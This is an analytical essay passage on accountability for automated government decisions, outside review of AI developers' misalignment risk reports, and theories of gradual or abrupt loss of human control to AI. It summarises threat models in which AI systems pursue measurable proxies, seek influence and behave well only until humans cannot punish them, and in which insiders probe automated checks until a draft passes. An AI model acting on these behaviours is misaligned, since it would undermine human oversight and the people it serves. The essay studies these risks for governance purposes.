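In *The Quest for Responsibility* (1998), Mark Bovens argued that the more people share responsibility, the less each of them bears. He favoured holding individuals responsible, provided that employees have a real opportunity to refuse an order or report wrongdoing.

In the invented benefits agency, the engineer who limited the AI agent to three documents contributed to the refusals but did not know how the minister ranked speed and accuracy. The caseworker who signed the refusals had under two minutes for each file. By Thompson's test, the agency's head probably has the weakest excuse, because he or she could have worked out by simple division that the caseworkers did not have time to read what they signed.

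### Responsibility gaps and moral crumple zones

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines which learn make it harder to assign responsibility. People normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because they can predict and control what it does. If the machine's behaviour changes once it is in use, perhaps nobody had enough control to deserve blame. Matthias called this a responsibility gap.

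The size of the responsibility gap depends on what someone must foresee to be responsible. The agency's contractor cannot predict which claims the AI agent will get wrong, but it can predict that there will be errors and measure how often they occur. Releasing the agent without measuring its error rate is a human choice, and the contractor can be held responsible for it. The law can also make the agency compensate claimants for every wrongful refusal, even when no one is to blame. A smaller gap remains when everyone took proper care and harm still followed. Compensation can repair some of that harm, but it won't satisfy a claimant who wants someone to admit fault.

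When responsibility is unclear, people tend to blame whoever was nearest to the failure. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone", because they protect the technology by taking the blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who had rarely practised handling this problem, stalled the aircraft. They made serious mistakes, but Elish argues that public attention focused on those mistakes and overlooked how the automation had shaped the situation.

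Kroll and colleagues see the AI industry pushing responsibility onto front-line developers and users. An inquiry can guard against this by recording what each person it criticises knew at the time and could have changed.

### Assigning duties in advance

Several writers argue that an institution can close most responsibility gaps by deciding beforehand who will answer for what. In 2024, Mitja Sienknecht proposed "proxy responsibility" for decisions on the use of force. Because a machine cannot bear responsibility, designated people or bodies accept it on the machine's behalf before anyone relies on its advice.

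A government could assign those duties by naming someone responsible for each step in the process that Müller and colleagues recommend for introducing such a system. Besides the integrators' own work, the steps include checking the training data with the intelligence services, testing and maintaining the system, and preparing for an emergency shutdown.

Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions already requires a state that acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use. Müller and colleagues argue that the article should cover systems that advise on going to war, but that a state cannot conclusively determine whether using such a system would be lawful if it cannot predict what the system will do. A duty to test and retest these systems would be easier to meet.

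Santoro would require suppliers to civilian government to prove, before winning a contract, that their systems respect set limits. These would include thresholds at which a person must review a case and an automatic pause when results leave the expected range.

An officer who is named as responsible for a system but lacks the power to stop it becomes a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for failures they could not prevent. Anyone given a duty therefore needs the information, time and authority to carry it out. At the benefits agency, the contractor's project manager could be responsible for testing every update on the fixed set of old claims, with the power to delay its release. The agency's head would answer for having enough caseworkers to review refusals, and the minister for how many delays she accepts to avoid one wrongful refusal. These duties should belong to the post and be handed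 over in writing, because the person who approved a system has often left by the time it fails.

### What outside overseers can do

People inside an institution have reasons to overlook its failures, so some of the checking has to come from outside.

| Overseer | What it can do | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Change the law, withhold money and question ministers in public | Members have little time or technical help, and a majority may protect its own ministers |
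| Court or tribunal | Order disclosure, cancel a decision or declare a method unlawful | Someone must bring a case, and a ruling for one person may leave the method in use |
| Auditor | Test random samples without waiting for a complaint | It can usually only recommend, and may check the paperwork instead of the decisions |
| Ombudsman | Investigate complaints without charge and look for patterns in them | It needs people to complain and officials to answer honestly, and often cannot enforce its findings |
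| Public inquiry | Compel witnesses and reconstruct the whole history | It starts after the harm, can take years and cannot make a government act on its report |

Robodebt continued despite scrutiny by a tribunal, an ombudsman and a Senate committee, until a court case and the Solicitor-General's advice ended it. Each overseer had only part of the power needed, so connecting them would help. The tribunal could send every overturned refusal to the auditor, who would sample similar cases and report to a legislative committee. If the auditor found the same error in more than a set share of the sampled cases, the minister would have, say, 30 days to suspend the method or defend it at a public hearing.

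### When courts trust the computer

In 1999 the British Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Self-employed sub-postmasters ran most of the branches, and the Post Office demanded that they cover any shortfall Horizon showed. Faults in the system caused it to show shortfalls that did not exist. Courts convicted more than 900 people of theft, false accounting and similar offences in cases that relied on Horizon data.

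Until 2000, prosecutors in England who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that rule after the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, found it impractical. Courts then presumed that a computer was working unless someone produced evidence that it was not. Sub-postmasters had to find that evidence, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records of Horizon's faults.

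Computers usually work, but the presumption that they do is less reliable in court, because a court sees only the cases in which something looks wrong. Suppose 12,000 branches each balance their accounts once a month, and a fault creates a false shortfall in one balance out of 10,000. The fault then produces about 14 false shortfalls a year. If real thefts cause another 20, roughly four in ten of the shortfalls are false, even though the system is right 99.99% of the time.

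In 2019 a High Court judge found that bugs in the Post Office's Horizon system could cause shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely. Parliament overturned hundreds of convictions in 2024. A public inquiry led by the retired judge Wyn Williams published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. It concluded that the Post Office had "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate", although employees knew or should have known otherwise.

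An auditor has limited power over a client that can dismiss it. The Post Office had also appointed outside reviewers, the forensic accountants Second Sight, in 2012. It received their interim report on defects in 2013 and ended their work in 2015.

If the old rule returned, a prosecutor might need an expert to vouch for every breath test and till receipt. Paul Marshall and colleagues proposed a compromise in 2020, under which the party relying on a computer record would first disclose its known faults, audits and security arrangements. The benefits agency should do the same at the appeals tribunal, because a log entry marking a file as "reviewed" proves only that a caseworker clicked a button.

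### Outside review of AI developers

AI developers publish their own assessments of how dangerous their models are, and outsiders have begun to check them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

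Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication or removed passages, though it did neither. Like an official who reads an intelligence report without the intercepts behind it, they could judge whether the evidence supported the conclusion but could not independently find out what the report left out.

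The terms have since improved. In October a team from METR began working with what Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls "employee-like access". Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the company cannot veto the team's conclusions. Anthropic can still remove confidential evidence. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the company redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was free to disclose the redactions, which at least lets readers give less weight to the published argument. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk was low, but thought Anthropic's models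 had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

The US government wants similar checks at other companies. On 3 December 2026 officials met Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which had signed a White House accord on AI. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story, reports that each company promised to set up an in-house team and appoint an outside auditor by 31 December, both to check that its models are safe. The companies also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 and will aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by then. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's description of the accord as "nonbinding", so the companies are not legally required to meet these deadlines.

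The deadlines allow an auditor to start a month before there are minimum standards to audit against. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the problem is deeper, because companies do not make standardised safety claims that an auditor could verify, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. An accountant can check a balance sheet because accountants agree on what one should contain. Until AI safety has comparable standards, evaluators who publish their evidence and reasoning are probably more useful than an auditor who certifies compliance. The reported commitments do not settle what the auditors may see or publish.

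### The order of correction

Suppose the benefits agency learns that a year of changes by its contractor caused 8,100 extra wrongful refusals. It should first stop further harm by holding every refusal letter while payments continue, which it can do before it knows the cause or whom to blame. Australia's government kept raising averaged debts for 15 months after receiving draft advice that they were unlawful.

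Before anyone repairs the software, someone outside the team under investigation should copy the logs, settings, model versions and messages. Repairs and routine deletion can erase the evidence, and people may also destroy it deliberately. In 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, warned it in writing after hearing that someone had ordered the shredding of minutes about problems with its Horizon software.

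Once the evidence is safe, the agency can return to an earlier method if staff can still run it. Caseworkers should decide the most urgent claims by hand while engineers test last year's software on current claims.

The agency must then find and compensate the people it harmed, including those who never appealed. It refused about 500,000 claims that year. Rereading them all at 12 minutes each would take 100,000 hours, or about 16 months of the caseworkers' entire review time. Instead, the agency can rerun the refused claims through the old version of the software and reread only those that version would have approved. If there are 25,000, reading them would take 17 days. This finds only errors that the software changes caused. To catch the rest, the agency should invite all other refused claimants to request a review, and check a random sample of their files. Compensation should cover consequences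 such as rent arrears as well as the missed benefit, and should not wait until the agency has settled who was at fault.

Repairs often change only the procedure. The agency might write a rule that the AI agent must receive every document in a file, but the engineer who set the old limit could later make an exception to the new rule. The agency should also remove the contractor's power to change that limit on its own, and let the head of the audit team block a release.

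Finally, the minister should set a date to check whether the repair worked and name who will check. Reviewers could read 400 randomly chosen refusals a month for three months. They should find about 48 errors if wrongful refusals are back at their old rate, and about 84 if nothing has improved. If they treat a count above 66 as a sign that the repair failed, chance would lead them to the wrong verdict at most about 2% of the time. The minister should decide in advance what will happen if the count is above 66.

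### What oversight costs

Checks reduce the time caseworkers have for the decisions themselves. If the agency required them to write a three-minute justification for every decision, the writing would take 500 hours a day, but they have only 300 hours for reading files. Requiring justifications only for refusals would still take 100 hours, a third of that time. Claimants would also wait longer for money they may need for this week's rent.

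Some of the paperwork would be defensive. Staff who expect an audit learn which phrases satisfy the auditor, and an AI agent can produce those phrases for every file. Kroll and colleagues list risk management performed for its own sake, without reducing risk, as one of the causes of disaster. An agency can test for this by hiding the written reasons from independent reviewers and asking them to decide the claims afresh. If the reviewers find as many errors in files with thorough justifications as in the others, the justifications aren't helping.

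*AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) identifies a drawback that may appear only after a change of government. To use AI lawfully, an administration has to turn broad legal principles into stable tests that pass some actions and flag others. These tests make violations easier to detect, but they also give a later government a map of what passes, which Peterson calls the "alignment surface".

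Peterson imagines a leader who wants to turn a regulator against political opponents while appearing to follow the law. In a traditional office, the leader must persuade many officials to interpret the rules selectively, and any of them might refuse or tell a journalist. An automated review process lets a few insiders revise a document until it passes. If each new wording of an unjustified refusal had a 10% chance of passing, there would be an 88% chance that at least one of 20 attempts passed.

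In Peterson's formal model, clear and auditable rules first reduce the danger by deterring blatant abuse. After that, further reforms that increase both auditability and standardisation can raise it again, because they mainly make the boundary easier to learn. This result follows from the model's assumptions, and Peterson has not measured how often governments behave this way. Vague rules can also help a hostile government, since loyal officials can interpret them however it wants. The argument seems strongest against relying on audits alone, and Peterson does not recommend abandoning them.

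The benefits agency can make its checks harder to exploit without making them secret. It should log every attempt, including rejected drafts, and let an auditor outside the minister's control see the log. Software should flag anyone who keeps resubmitting the same decision. Auditors should also examine who is refused benefits, because a campaign against one group may show up in the results even if every letter is properly worded.

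### Where to add friction

Deliberately slowing a decision is worthwhile when it brings in new evidence or a separate judgement and the decision would be hard to undo. Before the agency stops an existing payment, for example, a second caseworker could read the file without seeing the first one's conclusion. If each independently catches 60% of errors, together they catch 84%. If the second only countersigns a summary, they may catch little more than 60% together, and each may assume that the other has checked.

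The agency should not make it harder to take actions that limit harm, such as stopping the software, reporting a fault or paying someone it has wrongly refused. It also should not lengthen the appeal form or make rejecting a draft slower than approving one. When the agency adds a check, it should record which error the check is meant to catch, test the check with planted errors, and remove it if it catches almost none of them.

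## How to judge whether local drift adds up to a loss of political control

A minister can usually correct a drifting agency while the rest of the state still works. This becomes much harder if auditors, courts and the sources of information voters rely on are drifting too.

Many local drifts need not add up to much. Suppose each of 100 agencies drifts by about one percentage point, some towards refusing too many people and others towards refusing too few. If n agencies each drift by a typical amount σ, and the correlation between any two of them is ρ, their average typically moves by

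σ√((1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n).

Shared causes matter more than the number of agencies that drift. The average moves by only 0.1 points if the drifts are unrelated (ρ = 0), but by 0.55 points if the agencies buy similar software under similar budget pressure, so that ρ is 0.3.

Even a large shared drift is not a lasting loss if people can still undo it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only when people have lost both meaningful influence over civilisation's course and any realistic way to regain it. Delegation alone does not show that this has happened. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them, and adds that people can lose control at one level and still have it at a higher one. For example, a minister who cannot explain a particular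 refusal may still control how many people her agency refuses, and voters may still control whether she stays in office.

### Why states serve their citizens

The hypothesis in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well, for two reasons. People steer these systems deliberately, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy. The systems also need human labour and thought to function, which is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a state run without them.

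A state needs workers who pay taxes, officials who carry out its policies and soldiers who obey. Those people can strike, emigrate or refuse orders, so even a selfish government has reason to keep them reasonably content, healthy and educated. AI could weaken that reason. If companies replace their staff with software, less of the state's revenue will come from taxes on wages. AI agents could do the work of officials, and drones could do the work of soldiers.

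Competition makes it hard to limit automation, so citizens can lose influence even if nobody wants them to. A ministry that keeps slow human review costs more than one that does not, and a country that automates less may fall behind its rivals.

Kulveit and colleagues then argue that failing systems weaken one another. People normally use one system to repair another, as when voters make the state regulate a harmful industry. But citizens without wages have less money to spend on politics, and a state that needs them less has less reason to tax the companies that replaced them. The AI-made material that fills their culture may also persuade them that nothing is wrong. Eventually citizens might have no means to reverse the process.

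A government can have less reason to meet citizens' demands when less of its revenue depends on their work. Suppose citizens demand a reform that would cost the government 10% of its revenue, and half of them will stop working if it refuses. If 80% of revenue depends on their work, refusing costs 40%, so the government keeps more revenue by agreeing. If only 10% depends on it, refusing costs 5%, and a government that cared only about revenue would refuse.

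Real governments also face elections and courts, and people's votes still count legally after they lose their jobs. The argument therefore also depends on the claim that deliberate control will weaken, because AI systems increasingly draft laws, carry them out and shape what voters know. That claim is plausible, but it is harder to support than the one about revenue.

### The test of oil states

States funded by oil are the nearest parallel, since they can pay their officials and soldiers without taxing most citizens. In a 2001 study of 113 countries from 1971 to 1997, the political scientist Michael Ross found that oil exporters tended to be less democratic. He suggested that low taxes and generous spending reduced the demand for representation, and that oil money paid for repression.

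Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in 2011. They followed countries over time, as far back as 1800, and found no sign that growing dependence on oil or minerals made governments more authoritarian. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that oil seemed to hinder moves to democracy only after governments took over the industry in the 1970s. Until then, foreign companies had kept much of the profit.

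Norway was already a stable democracy when it struck oil in 1969, and it still is one. There is thus stronger evidence that oil money helps autocrats survive than that it ruins established democracies. A gradual loss of political control in today's democracies would require the second kind of effect.

AI could also reduce a government's dependence on its people more than oil does. The Shah of Iran had plenty of oil revenue, but in 1978 his oil workers went on strike, and in February 1979 the army declared itself neutral. A government with automated oilfields and an automated army would not have faced either problem. But profits from AI go first to companies, which the state must tax and which may resist it, whereas oil money often goes directly to the government. Several Gulf monarchies treat their citizens generously while giving them little say in government, so rising living standards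 would not show that citizens had kept political control.

### Other routes to the same loss

Kulveit and colleagues describe one of several ways in which small changes could end in a lasting loss. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes decisive from accumulative risks. A decisive risk is an abrupt, large-scale event, usually caused by a single superintelligent system. An accumulative risk is a build-up of smaller disruptions that weakens society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

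Kasirzadeh's example is set in 2040, after years of AI-made disinformation, surveillance, unemployment and insecure devices have worn down trust and economic stability. A cyberattack then cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, people do not believe official announcements, and governments are too busy with their own crises to help one another. In the terms used earlier for failures, this is an earthquake, because its causes are slow and its outcome is fast. Kulveit and colleagues describe something closer to global warming, where the outcome is slow too.

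One objection is that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread everywhere, but most institutions survived it, so it does not support the claim that the damage would be permanent.

One of the two stories that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano told in *What failure looks like* (2019) is about proxies. Machine learning is better at achieving what people can measure, such as fewer reported crimes, than what they want, which is less crime. For a while people notice the gap and choose better measures. Eventually that also becomes too complicated for them, so they automate it and judge the result by another measure. A police force might then drive down complaints by suppressing them. Meanwhile, people may really be getting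 richer, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

Christiano's other story is about systems that seek influence. Such a system would score well in training, because doing what people want is a good way to gain influence, and it would keep behaving well as long as people could punish it. Its incentives would change once society could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together. A war or a natural disaster might then set off a rapid cascade of failures. In a quieter version, generals give an order and nothing happens. Christiano does not claim to know how often training would produce such systems.

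In either story, the more people delegate, the harder it becomes to reverse course. Christiano told the podcast AXRP (2021) that once AI systems do most of the world's work, people will eventually be unable to undo the change, because almost everyone doing anything, machines included, will oppose undoing it.

Andrew Critch gave more weight to competition in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes* (2021). A robust agent-agnostic process reaches the same result regardless of who carries out each step. For example, a group walking to a restaurant still arrives even if different people take the lead or someone wanders off.

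In Critch's main example, companies adopt software that automates management because companies without it lose business. The automated companies trade mostly with one another, grow until people cannot stop them, and eventually use up resources that people need to live. In one of Critch's variations, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, regulators demand regular reports on the companies' activities, but countries with looser rules attract the companies, and stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. Correcting one company or one AI system would not prevent this outcome, so Critch would also reduce the competitive pressure. The example assumes that countries fail to agree on common rules, which is the step most open to doubt.

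| Account | What drives the loss | Do AI systems need to have the wrong aims? | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kulveit and colleagues | Institutions stop needing people | No, they may serve the institutions that own them | Slowly |
| Kasirzadeh, accumulative risk | Separate harms use up society's ability to recover | No, misuse and ordinary faults are enough | Abruptly, after a slow build-up |
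| Christiano, proxies | Systems pursue what people can measure | Yes, but without seeking power | Slowly |
| Christiano, influence-seeking | Systems behave well until they no longer need to | Yes | Usually abruptly |
| Critch | Competition removes slower, human-run organisations | Yes, but replacing one system would not help | Slowly |

### Whether resistance would work

The fullest sociological criticism comes from Jedlička (2026) of the Czech Academy of Sciences. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, he argues that Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh count only feedback that makes matters worse, so the societies they describe slide towards disaster almost without opposition. Jedlička expects people to interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight over it, as English textile workers did when they broke machines in 1811–12. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly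 to win limits on the use of AI. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than the machine-breakers were.

Jedlička also expects countries to diverge, because the European Union, China and the United States have such different institutions. The "social singularity" of the title is the point at which people react to expected AI strongly enough to redirect its development, possibly before the technology arrives.

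The charge is slightly overstated. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries and leaves open when corrective feedback can no longer contain the damage. Christiano and Critch, whom Jedlička does not examine closely, both describe attempts at reform, but they mostly assume that resistance fails and say little about when it might succeed. Jedlička's examples don't settle that either. The British government sent troops against the machine-breakers and the machines spread, while the screenwriters won their limits. Jedlička also accepts that some paths may still end in disempowerment, and that past societies' luck in escaping technological traps doesn't guarantee that future ones will escape.

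A small model shows what the two sides would have to settle. Let D be the share of political control that people have lost, from 0 to 1. Each year the loss feeds on itself at a rate r, and corrections such as strikes, lawsuits and elections undo it at a rate k:

D(t+1) = D(t) + (r − k)·D(t).

If the loss of control, D, grows at a rate r of 10% a year and nobody corrects anything, it doubles in about seven years. If corrections reduce it at a rate k of 12% a year, it shrinks. But k may fall as people lose the means to resist. If k = 15% × (1 − D), for example, the two rates are equal when D is one third. The loss shrinks if D is below that point and keeps growing if D is above it.

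In effect, Jedlička argues that k starts high, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that it falls. Both could be right, in which case the outcome depends on how early people act. The numbers here are invented, and nobody has measured either rate for a real country. But an investigator can at least record whether attempts at correction are succeeding less often than before.

### Whether honest AI advisers would prevent it

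*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) makes a different objection. If developers learn to build AI systems that are truthful and do what their users want, the leaders of the main states and AI companies will have advisers who warn them that they are about to lose control. There are few such leaders, so they could agree to hold back. People would also still own the capital that earns the income, or could tax the machines' earnings. The essay puts the chance that all humans lose power in such a world at about a tenth of the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI or extreme concentration of power. That figure is a guess in self-described rough notes.

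Kulveit replies that this overestimates how freely leaders act even now. Prime ministers and chief executives largely serve the institutions they nominally run, and developers do not train today's AI systems to represent individual people. An adviser might correctly warn a prime minister that the state no longer serves its citizens, then decline to help reform it because the government's own rules forbid doing so. The emperors of the Chancellor Trap also had advisers they could not easily check.

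Other defenders of the hypothesis describe a contest between two teams of people and AI. One team asks its AI to make it as powerful as possible, while the other asks for the same but insists that its people stay in charge. If that condition puts the second team at any disadvantage, the first team should win, but its people would no longer be in charge. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, made a similar argument in an interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin. He said competition could disempower people even if everyone's personal AI were perfectly loyal.

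Critics reply that the first team's members also want to keep their power, and that staying in charge may reduce output once rather than slow growth every year. A one-time loss would do much less damage. Suppose two countries start with equal economies and the less cautious one grows by 8% a year. If caution reduces the other country's output by 10% once but doesn't slow its growth, its economy stays 10% smaller. If caution holds its growth to 3% a year, after 20 years its economy is less than two fifths the size of its rival's. Neither side has shown which case is closer to the truth.

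The objection is much stronger against the claim that all of humanity loses power than against the narrower claim that citizens do. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that most people could lose influence while a few officials and owners of capital keep theirs. Most voters would then have lost political control, even if other people still had it.

The same essay suggests waiting, since a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and respond. That is reasonable only if they will still be able to correct the problem after the delay. The essay also argues that handing decisions to a well-aligned AI could be a great improvement, given how badly people often decide. This may be true, but a government can test it safely only if it can take those decisions back when the results are bad.

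Some people expect a sudden seizure of power, by a misaligned system or by a few people with obedient machines, rather than a gradual loss of control. Gradual automation could make such a seizure easier by creating the single points of failure that Torges describes in armed forces. Evidence of slow delegation therefore does not by itself suggest that control would be lost gradually rather than suddenly.

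### What would have to be measured

A government could start by measuring the share of consequential decisions that its officials can still reverse. It would define "consequential" in advance, for example as any decision that takes away someone's income, home or liberty, so that millions of reminder letters don't dominate the count. Each year an outside body would draw 200 such decisions at random and ask officials to reverse them in a rehearsal. If they reversed 150 within the time allowed, the estimated share would be 75%, give or take 6 percentage points. For a decision that nobody can undo, such as an air strike, the test would be whether someone could have stopped it in time.

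Replacing a decision system is harder than reversing one of its decisions, so the time and cost of replacement need a separate measure. At 20 minutes a claim, the invented benefits agency would need 417 caseworkers to decide all 10,000 daily claims by hand, and it has 50. If it can recruit and train 100 a year, returning to manual decisions would take nearly four years. If it has let most of its experienced trainers go and can train only 50 a year, the return would take more than seven. A government elected for four years to end the automation could therefore keep its promise only at the faster rate, and only just. The length of an electoral term is a useful limit because voters cannot easily enforce a change that takes longer than the term of the government they elected to make it.

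The most direct test of political control is whether elections change what automated systems do. When a new minister alters a policy, reviewers can mark in advance which of 2,000 test claims should have a different result. If 200 should change and the software changes 150 of them as intended, it has made 75% of the intended changes. Reviewers should also count results that changed when they should not have.

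Local elections allow a better comparison, between towns where a party that promised to change an automated system narrowly won and towns where it narrowly lost, since such towns are usually alike in other ways. Researchers would also need a baseline from policies that officials carry out by hand, because long before AI, elections changed less than voters hoped. In 2014 Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied 1,779 American policy questions and found that average citizens' preferences had almost no independent effect once they accounted for the preferences of the wealthy and of interest groups. Other researchers pointed out that middle-income and wealthy Americans agreed on about nine in ten of those questions, which makes it hard to separate the two groups' influence.

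Dependence on a few suppliers matters because it gives many drifts a shared cause. A standard measure adds up the squares of the suppliers' market shares. Ten suppliers with a tenth of government work each score 0.10, while a single supplier scores 1. But if eight of the ten build their products on the same underlying model, the score for models is

0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.66.

Officials who looked only at contracts would miss most of this dependence. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* warns that when similar AI agents fail together, their shared mistake looks like agreement. Three agents that are each wrong on 5% of cases will all be wrong about once in 8,000 cases if they are independent, but once in 20 if they are effectively copies of one another. Officials can test for this by giving the same difficult cases to every system they use and counting the errors that coincide.

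### What data exist now

The best existing data concern how much states depend on their citizens. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, publishes its members' tax revenue every year. On average, about half of it comes from personal income taxes and social contributions, which come mostly from wages. A sustained fall in that share as automation spreads would support the first part of Kulveit and colleagues' argument, though not the conclusion that governments had stopped serving people.

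Records of how governments use AI are sparser. Britain and the Netherlands publish registers of algorithms used in public bodies, and American federal agencies listed more than 1,700 uses of AI in their 2024 inventory. These lists help identify systems to examine, but they don't count the decisions that officials could reverse. Procurement records name the contractor but often leave out the underlying model or cloud service. Market surveys fill part of that gap by showing, for example, that Amazon, Microsoft and Google took about 60% of the world's spending on cloud infrastructure in 2025.

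Political scientists also rate every country's elections, courts and legislatures each year, in projects such as V-Dem. Those ratings would probably reflect a coup or a rigged vote, but they were not designed to detect when the winner of a free election cannot change the software.

No government appears to publish the share of decisions it can reverse, the time it would need to replace its main automated systems, or how much of a new minister's instruction reaches those systems, but individual cases give some idea. Australia's Robodebt scheme continued through the elections of 2016 and 2019, which the governing coalition won. Labor won in 2022 and set up the Royal Commission it had promised, so that election did change what the state did, but the scheme had already ended.

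### What the next years could show

The hypotheses predict different patterns, which governments and researchers should write down before the results arrive.

| Evidence | Gradual loss | Abrupt loss | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rehearsed reversals | Officials succeed less often each year, in many countries | Success holds up, then collapses within days or weeks | Success holds steady or improves while automation grows |
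| Time to replace a major system | Grows past an electoral term | May look normal until the event | Stays well within a term |
| Instructions from new governments | Change less and less of what systems do | Systems or armed forces suddenly ignore valid orders | Change as much as they did before automation |
| Strikes, lawsuits and new laws | Continue, but achieve less each time | Stop because someone uses automated force or surveillance against them | Lead to reversals that last |
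| Suppliers | Governments try to leave and cannot | One supplier or attacker disables or captures many systems at once | Governments replace suppliers without losing services |

Loss of control may well be partly gradual and partly abrupt. If officials' success in rehearsals fell for several years and an attack then left the government unable to regain control, that would fit Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk better than a purely gradual or purely abrupt account. If institutions recovered from a serious failure within weeks, that would be evidence against a lasting loss of control, however much damage the failure did.

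Growth in the use of AI is weak evidence either way, because a government can delegate many decisions and still be able to take them back. If one country lost control, that would not show that the process was global. Nor would one country's successful resistance refute Christiano or Critch, who expect cautious countries to fall behind. To test that prediction, researchers would have to follow cautious countries for years and see whether they kept both their restrictions and their influence.

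Good results in every row would be reassuring about present systems, but much less so about the far more capable ones Christiano has in mind. Evidence from elections will also come slowly. Thirty democracies that vote every four years would hold fewer than 40 national elections in five years, and probably only a handful would bring in a government that had clearly promised to change an automated system. Rehearsed reversals could produce useful figures within a year, and a government can start them without first settling the dispute about humanity's future.
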